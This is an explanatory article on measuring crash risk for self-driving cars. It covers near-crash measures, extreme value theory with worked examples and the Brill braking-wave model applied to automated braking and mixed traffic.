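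Suppose a faulty software release then doubles Waymo's true rate to 2.56, and the cars have 26 crashes in the next 10 million miles. Ordinary updating raises the estimate only to 1.70, because the older miles outweigh the new ones. If the agency had cut the weight of the old evidence to a fifth when the release came out, the estimate would be 2.04. But discounting old evidence also makes the estimate move more when a release has changed nothing and the fleet has, by chance, had more crashes than usual that month. How much to discount depends on how much the software changed, which the company knows but the agency usually doesn't.

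## Can near-crashes and crash mechanisms predict what past crashes cannot?

Engineers can estimate crash risk without years of crash records, either from near-crashes or from a model of how a crash happens. Estimates from near-crashes have roughly matched police records in some studies, but small changes in the statistics can alter the estimates enormously. In the mechanism model described here, an engineer can replace a human driver with an automated system, but the model covers only rear-end collisions on freeways. Nobody seems to have checked either approach against crashes on roads with many self-driving cars.

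Both approaches are meant to save time. As *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out, traditional crash-frequency analysis needs many years of observations to give stable estimates, and people get hurt while the data accumulate. The delay is a bigger problem for self-driving cars because their software changes often.

### Two ways to measure a near-crash

Time to collision is the time left before two road users hit each other if both maintain their current speed and direction. It equals the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Analysts usually keep the lowest value from each encounter.

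Time to collision misses some dangerous situations. When two cars travel 5 meters apart at the same freeway speed, the gap isn't shrinking, so their time to collision is infinite, even though the second driver would have almost no time to react if the first one braked.

Post-encroachment time suits paths that cross. It is the time between the first road user leaving the spot where the paths cross and the second one reaching it. If a pedestrian steps clear of a car's path and the car passes 1.2 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. This measure needs no assumption about what either road user would have done next, but it can't trigger a warning because it can only be calculated after the encounter is over.

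Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, reviewed 56 sources and concluded that no single measure is valid for every kind of encounter. They recommend ordinary time to collision for one car following another, and post-encroachment time for crossing paths and for pedestrians and cyclists. For vehicles that turn or meet at an angle, researchers can use a two-dimensional time to collision. One version treats each vehicle as a rectangle, assumes the driver will hold the current steering and acceleration, and calculates when the rectangles would touch.

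Identifying near-crashes depends on the sensors as well as the formula. Salah and colleagues warn that a roadside system can do well on standard vehicle-detection tests and still produce tracks too unstable to identify near-crashes. If the software loses a car behind a truck or mixes up two cars, the track can show a near-crash that never happened.

### From near-crashes to a crash probability

Researchers increasingly use extreme value theory to estimate the number of crashes from near-crashes. Hydrologists use the same branch of statistics to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. The method extrapolates from the most severe recorded events to more severe ones that haven't been recorded.

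The analyst divides a recording into blocks, such as hours, and keeps the closest encounter in each block. Because the theory is usually written for the largest values rather than the smallest, the analyst puts a minus sign in front of each time to collision. An encounter with 2 seconds to spare becomes −2.0, and a collision is 0. The generalized extreme value distribution then gives the probability that the worst encounter in a block stays below x:

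G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ is roughly the worst encounter in a typical block. The scale σ describes how much the worst encounter varies between blocks, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the probability of more extreme encounters falls. The probability of a crash in one block is 1 − G(0).

As an invented example, suppose an intersection has a location of −2.0 seconds, a scale of 0.4 and a shape of −0.1. Then

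1 + (−0.1) × (0 + 2.0) / 0.4 = 0.5

0.5^10 ≈ 0.00098

1 − e^(−0.00098) ≈ 0.001 crashes per block.

With one-hour blocks, that comes to about 8.6 crashes a year. Suppose the city retimes the signals and the location moves to −2.3 seconds. The 0.5 becomes 0.425, and the probability drops to about 0.0002, or 1.7 crashes a year. Giving drivers an extra 0.3 seconds in the worst encounter of a typical hour cuts predicted crashes to about a fifth. A hundred hours of recording before the change and a hundred after would be enough to detect the shift, while the city would need about a year of police records on each side to see the same improvement.

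The weak point is the shape, which has a huge effect on the answer and is hard to estimate. With the original location and scale, the example gives:

| Shape | Crash probability per block | Crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0067 | 59 |
| −0.1 | 0.00098 | 8.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.0001 | 0.8 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

When the shape parameter is −0.2, the distribution ends exactly at the point of collision, so the model gives a crash zero probability. With a hundred blocks, the standard error of the shape parameter is typically about 0.08, which is too large to rule out the value in either the first row or the last.

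The same problem shows up in real work. At one of the five English intersections that Liu and colleagues simulated, the estimate was 1.79 crashes a year when they fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results. When they pooled the same near-crashes and fitted them once, the estimate was 0.01. The police had recorded one crash a year. (Liu and colleagues used a related method that keeps every encounter beyond a chosen threshold instead of one per block.)

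They also calculated a yearly rate by multiplying the hourly rate for a weekday morning peak by the number of hours in a year, which treats every hour as rush hour. Their estimates were still close to the police figures, so another error may have offset this one.

### Self-driving cars as observers

The recordings that self-driving companies have published also contain near-crashes, so researchers can study a whole street without installing cameras.

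*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024) used Waymo recordings from six sites in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The recordings were divided into 422 blocks, each covering 20 seconds of one pair of vehicles on conflicting paths. Letting the distribution depend on the vehicles' speed and acceleration improved the fit in all three cities.

They then compared the number of severe near-crashes that the model predicted with the number found in the recordings. Added up over the six sites, the figures are:

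| Time to collision below | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 4.8 | 2 |
| 0.3 seconds | 8.8 | 6 |
| 0.5 seconds | 22.4 | 15 |
| 0.7 seconds | 49.0 | 38 |

The model predicted too many near-crashes at each of these levels. The excess was proportionally largest at the level closest to a collision, but only two cases were observed there, too few to give a reliable ratio. If the pattern continues to zero, the model also predicts too many crashes. The researchers couldn't check this by matching the sites to police records, because Waymo had removed exact places, dates and times from the data to protect people's privacy.

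In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (crash occurrence risk), Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) used recordings from known locations along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, which they divided into 10 intersections and 18 stretches of road between them. Cars from Argo AI, a former self-driving company backed by Ford, made the 11-second recordings in 2021. The researchers measured near-crashes between vehicles and also how close vehicles came to hitting curbs and medians. They had to filter out many ordinary turns, because a turning car appears to be heading for the curb until the driver straightens the wheel.

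A single intersection has few severe encounters, so the researchers fitted the data from all the sites together. Each site got its own estimates, but the estimates for sites with little data drew on the average for the street. Kamel, Sayed and Fu deal with the shortage of severe near-crashes in a similar way in *Real-time safety analysis using autonomous vehicle data*.

The Miami researchers set aside 30% of the blocks to test how well the model could identify the severe near-crashes among them. They report the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen severe case above a randomly chosen milder one; random guessing would score 0.5. For encounters between vehicles, the model scored 0.89 between intersections and 0.82 at intersections. For near-crashes with curbs and medians, it scored 0.79 between intersections and 0.75 at intersections.

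These scores don't show that the model could have predicted the encounter beforehand, or that it can predict crashes. Its inputs include the distance between the two vehicles and their relative speed at the moment of the near-crash. Time to collision depends mainly on those two quantities, so a model given both should be good at identifying which encounters had a short time to collision.

The shape parameter is a problem here too. For encounters between vehicles at intersections, it is −0.31 in the researchers' simpler model and −0.68 (95% interval −1.31 to −0.31) in the one they prefer. With the preferred model's baseline location and scale, the distribution ends 1.1 seconds short of a collision, so crashes are possible only in encounters whose speeds, distances and other features shift it far enough toward zero. In the simpler model, the baseline distribution ends almost exactly at the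 point of collision.

Anis and colleagues couldn't test the Miami model against crashes either, because the locations in police records were too imprecise to match crashes with particular near-crashes. The recordings also aren't typical of the street, since Argo AI selected scenes with a lot of interaction or unusual behavior. The researchers say their risk figures describe those conditions and don't predict the number of crashes.

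Singh, Ali and Haque (2024) studied the same street in *A Bayesian extreme value theory modelling framework to assess corridor-wide pedestrian safety*. They measured post-encroachment times between vehicles and pedestrians in Argo AI's recordings and estimated how often vehicles hit pedestrians. They did compare their estimates with the historical number of pedestrian crashes, and judged them reasonable. Keeping one value per block worked better than keeping every value beyond a threshold, although Liu and colleagues had chosen the threshold method because earlier research favored it.

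The result from Singh and colleagues is encouraging, but matching the past number of crashes on one street is easier than predicting how that number will change. An agency that already has the crash record doesn't need the estimate. The method would be more useful if it correctly predicted crashes after a new signal, a new road layout or the arrival of a robotaxi fleet.

Predicting near-crashes is a separate problem from estimating how many of them would have become crashes, though researchers sometimes report success at the first as though it settled both. Safe-D, for example, lists as a highlight a technique that accurately predicted 84% of potential rear-end near-crashes. Such a technique may still help a warning system.

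### When the driver is a machine

The same near-crash may be less dangerous when a machine is driving, because the machine may react faster. Gary Davis, a civil engineering professor at the University of Minnesota, and his colleagues use average reaction times of 1.5 seconds for human drivers and 1.04 seconds for an automatic braking system in *Traffic Density versus Rear-End Crash Risk on Freeways*. Suppose that a car moving at 15 meters per second (34 mph) is 30 meters from a stopped truck, so the time to collision is 2 seconds, and that the driver or system has only now detected the truck. The braking needed after the reaction time is

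speed / [2 × (time to collision − reaction time)]

The human driver would need to decelerate at 15 / (2 × 0.5), or 15 m/s², which is far more than ordinary brakes and tires can achieve, so the driver will hit the truck unless there is room to swerve. The automatic system would need to decelerate at 15 / (2 × 0.96), or 7.8 m/s². That is hard braking, but the system that Davis and colleagues describe can manage about 8.8 m/s², so it can stop in time.

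A crash probability fitted to human near-crashes would therefore overestimate the danger of such encounters for an automated car. For a similar reason, Sinha and colleagues excluded conflicts in which the automated car was the one behind from their motorway simulation. The Miami model groups encounters by location, not by type of driver, so it can't show whether the difference matters in practice. No published study seems to have tested this directly.

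Software can also have serious faults that produce very few near-crashes. Extreme value theory assumes that crashes are extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near-crashes. That is plausible for people, who misjudge gaps by varying amounts and occasionally by enough to crash. But if software fails to recognize an object, the car may drive normally until it hits the object. Waymo's cars also entered closed freeway lanes without necessarily coming close to another vehicle, so those incidents might not register as near-crashes.

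One remedy would be to fit a separate distribution for each pairing of human drivers and self-driving cars. Researchers would have to check each distribution against crashes and repeat the work after major software changes. This would take much longer than analyzing a few days of recordings, so the method would lose some of its main advantage.

### How a braking wave becomes a crash

Davis and colleagues argue that a safety finding applies to new traffic only if crashes there happen in a similar way. Engineers cannot use the Highway Safety Manual's equations to check this for automated cars, because the equations have no term for reaction time or braking. A mechanism model avoids this problem by including the driver's reaction time as a number that the engineer can change.

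Their model builds on one that E. A. Brill published in 1972, which explains how a braking wave on a freeway can end in a rear-end collision. In Brill's model, a line of cars travels at a common speed v₀ until the first driver brakes to a stop with deceleration a₀. Each driver behind keeps a following time h, reacts after a time r, and then brakes only as hard as necessary.

A driver whose reaction time equals the following time starts braking at the same point on the road as the driver ahead and can brake equally gently. A driver whose reaction time is longer passes that point before braking, so has to brake harder and stop in a shorter distance, which leaves the next driver less room too. A driver whose reaction time is shorter than the following time can brake more gently and restore some of the lost room for the drivers behind.

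For the nth driver behind the first, the distance needed is equal to the distance available when

v₀rₙ + v₀²/(2aₙ) = v₀hₙ + v₀²/(2aₙ₋₁)

Dividing by v₀ and adding up the equations for all the drivers so far gives

v₀/(2aₙ) = v₀/(2a₀) − Sₙ

where Sₙ is the sum of the differences r − h. A collision happens when the nth driver would have to brake harder than the maximum possible deceleration, a_max. That point comes when

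Sₙ > v₀(a_max − a₀) / (2a₀a_max)

Take a speed of 24.6 meters per second (55 mph), a first driver who brakes at 3.05 m/s², and a maximum of 6.7 m/s². The limit is

24.6 × (6.7 − 3.05) / (2 × 3.05 × 6.7) ≈ 2.2 seconds.

If every driver's following time is 0.3 seconds shorter than his or her reaction time, the braking required increases down the line:

| Follower | Sum of differences (seconds) | Braking needed (m/s²) |
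|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 3rd | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 7th | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| 8th | 2.4 | 7.5, which is impossible |

Suppose eight drivers are following a lead car in a line, and the eighth hits the seventh. Police would probably blame the eighth driver, even though that driver reacted as fast as the other seven and followed no more closely. A crash database would record one driver's error, although all eight contributed equally to the crash.

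In real traffic the differences vary, so the sum moves up and down from one driver to the next in a random walk. Brill proved that a crash is certain somewhere in an endless line of cars if reaction times are longer than following times on average, but that a line of any length may stop safely if they are shorter on average.

The model also explains why rear-end crashes are most likely in moderately heavy traffic. On a nearly empty freeway, drivers are far apart. In a severe jam, they are close together but moving slowly, so the following time is long again. In moderately heavy traffic, they drive fast and close together. With typical values for a freeway lane, Davis and colleagues found that the average following time is less than 1.5 seconds when there are about 24 to 35 vehicles per kilometer of lane. The chance that a braking wave causes a collision peaks within that range, at about 8%.

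This helped them interpret a puzzling result on Interstate 35W in Minneapolis. Minnesota had converted the shoulder of one section into a toll lane at busy times, and rear-end crashes there roughly tripled. The same project had also removed a bottleneck, which shifted congestion onto this section, but a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the increase in crashes to the new lane. The researchers fitted a regression that allowed risk to rise and then fall as the road filled up, a form suggested by Brill's model. Once they accounted for congestion, they found no direct effect of the lane.

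### Fifty-one filmed waves

The most direct test of the model uses video of braking waves in one lane of Interstate 94, near downtown Minneapolis. Indrajit Chatterjee, one of Davis's co-authors, measured each driver's speed, reaction time, following time and braking in 51 waves. He used a version of the formula that allows for cars traveling at different speeds.

| What happened | Waves | Waves in which the formula indicated a collision |
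|---|---|---|
| Everyone stopped safely | 35 | 0 |
| A driver avoided a collision by swerving | 11 | 11 |
| Crash | 5 | 3 |

The formula was right about all 35 harmless waves and all 11 in which a driver swerved out of the lane. It missed two crashes. In one, a driver suddenly changed into a lane of slower traffic and hit the car ahead. In the other, the driver seems to have been distracted and showed no sign of braking.

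The result shows that small shortfalls adding up from driver to driver can account for most of these events. It doesn't show that the model can forecast them, because Chatterjee took the reaction times and braking from the same waves he was trying to explain. Once those are known, much of the outcome follows from the physics. The two crashes the formula missed also suggest a limit on forecasting, since a distracted driver or a bad lane change can cause a crash in any traffic.

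A second test came closer to a forecast. Davis and colleagues used traffic density to predict the chance of a crash or near-crash on the same stretch of freeway in each 15-minute period between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. They combined Brill's model with 83 weekdays of sensor data on how often braking waves occurred. The predictions agreed reasonably well with records from 2012 and 2013, and both peaked at middle densities, as expected. Many of the inputs again came from the same road.

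### Replacing the driver

To apply the model to automated cars, Davis and colleagues replaced the values for human drivers with measurements from vehicles then on sale. They imagined a lane in which every car follows the one ahead using adaptive cruise control and stops using automatic emergency braking.

The braking figures came from tests of two 2017 Toyota Corollas. The cars began to brake 0.94 seconds after giving a warning, and the researchers added 0.1 seconds for detecting the hazard, for a total of 1.04 seconds. The figures for following time came from tests of another car's cruise control, which lets the driver choose how much distance to keep from the car ahead.

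At the shortest setting, these automated cars' following time falls below 1.04 seconds in heavy traffic, at densities of about 33 to 45 vehicles per kilometer, so a braking wave in a long enough line is likely to end in a crash. At 55 mph, the published settings give a following time of about 0.96 seconds, so each car falls short by about 0.08 seconds. Because these cars can brake harder than the drivers in the earlier example, the limit on the total shortfall is about 2.6 seconds. It would take about 33 cars to reach that limit, compared with eight of those drivers.

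At the longest setting, the following time never falls below 2 seconds, and each car has about a second to spare. Every crash probability the researchers calculated for this setting was below 1 in 10 billion per braking wave. So the same car can be risky or extremely safe, depending on the following distance its driver selects.

The 1 in 10 billion figure is not a realistic crash rate, because the calculation assumes that the braking system always detects the car ahead and that its reaction time varies only slightly around the average. In the PARTS studies, automatic braking prevented only about half of the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead. The model also treats the cars' reaction times as independent, but a shared fault could make several cars in the line react late together.

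The probabilities also apply only once a braking wave has started. All seven cruise control systems in one set of tests tended to amplify changes in speed, so cars like these might create more waves, even if each wave was less likely to cause a crash.

### One patient car in a line of impatient drivers

Davis and colleagues suggest future work on mixtures of automated and older vehicles. Brill's formula extends easily to such a mixture because each vehicle adds its own difference between reaction time and following time. The example below uses invented values for the self-driving car.

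Suppose that human drivers are each 0.3 seconds short, as before, and that a self-driving car follows at 2.5 seconds and reacts in 1.0, which leaves it 1.5 seconds to spare. After five human drivers, the sum has reached 1.5 seconds and the fifth is braking at 4.9 m/s². The self-driving car behind them brings the sum back to zero and can stop at 3.05 m/s², as gently as the first car in the line. If every sixth vehicle is a self-driving car like this, the sum never goes above 1.5 seconds, and the wave passes down a line of any length without a crash.

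A moderate share of self-driving cars would reduce this type of crash but not eliminate it, because some long runs of human drivers would remain. If the vehicles are in random order and one in six is self-driving, about 23% of the self-driving cars will have at least eight human drivers in a row behind them, and a run that long can still reach the limit.

A long following time protects the drivers behind only if the self-driving car uses the spare time to brake no harder than it needs to. If it stops at 6 m/s² instead, perhaps because its software treats a routine slowdown as an emergency, the driver behind has only about 0.2 seconds of the limit left. That driver is 0.3 seconds short, so they would need to brake at 7.0 m/s² and would hit the self-driving car. Somebody who cuts into the gap also removes part of the protection.

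Self-driving cars may not keep such long following times on freeways. Waymo's long gaps were recorded mostly on city streets, and Lyu and colleagues found that at higher speeds, automated cars followed more closely than people did.

The Minneapolis videos are also relevant to the worry that people follow self-driving cars too closely. In Chatterjee's data, drivers' reaction times were on average 0.95 seconds shorter for each second less of following time. Wen, Cui and Jian found that people followed self-driving cars about 0.15 seconds more closely than other cars. Each such driver would add 0.15 seconds to the sum if reaction times stayed the same, but less than 0.01 seconds if they shortened as the Minneapolis data suggest.

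The second figure may be too optimistic because the data compare different drivers. People who follow closely may be more alert in general, but that wouldn't mean a driver becomes more alert by moving closer. Someone who follows a robotaxi closely because it drives smoothly might even pay less attention.

### One freeway and one type of crash

The evidence for the mechanism model comes mainly from a single stretch of freeway, and Davis and colleagues call their findings promising but not final. The braking system they used dates from 2017, and newer ones may react faster or detect more hazards. The formula could easily be updated with better values, but companies rarely publish data on the reaction times and braking behavior of self-driving cars.

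The model also covers only rear-end collisions in braking waves, but most robotaxi driving so far has been on city streets. For now, the model is more relevant to privately owned cars with cruise control and automatic braking, which are already common on freeways.

Other types of crash need models of their own mechanisms. Davis has used similar models to explain why shifting left-turn lanes sideways, or installing crosswalk signals that pedestrians activate, changes the number of crashes. He and his colleagues say that finding out how a change to a road prevents crashes is harder than building such models. Many of the measured effects that agencies rely on come without that explanation.
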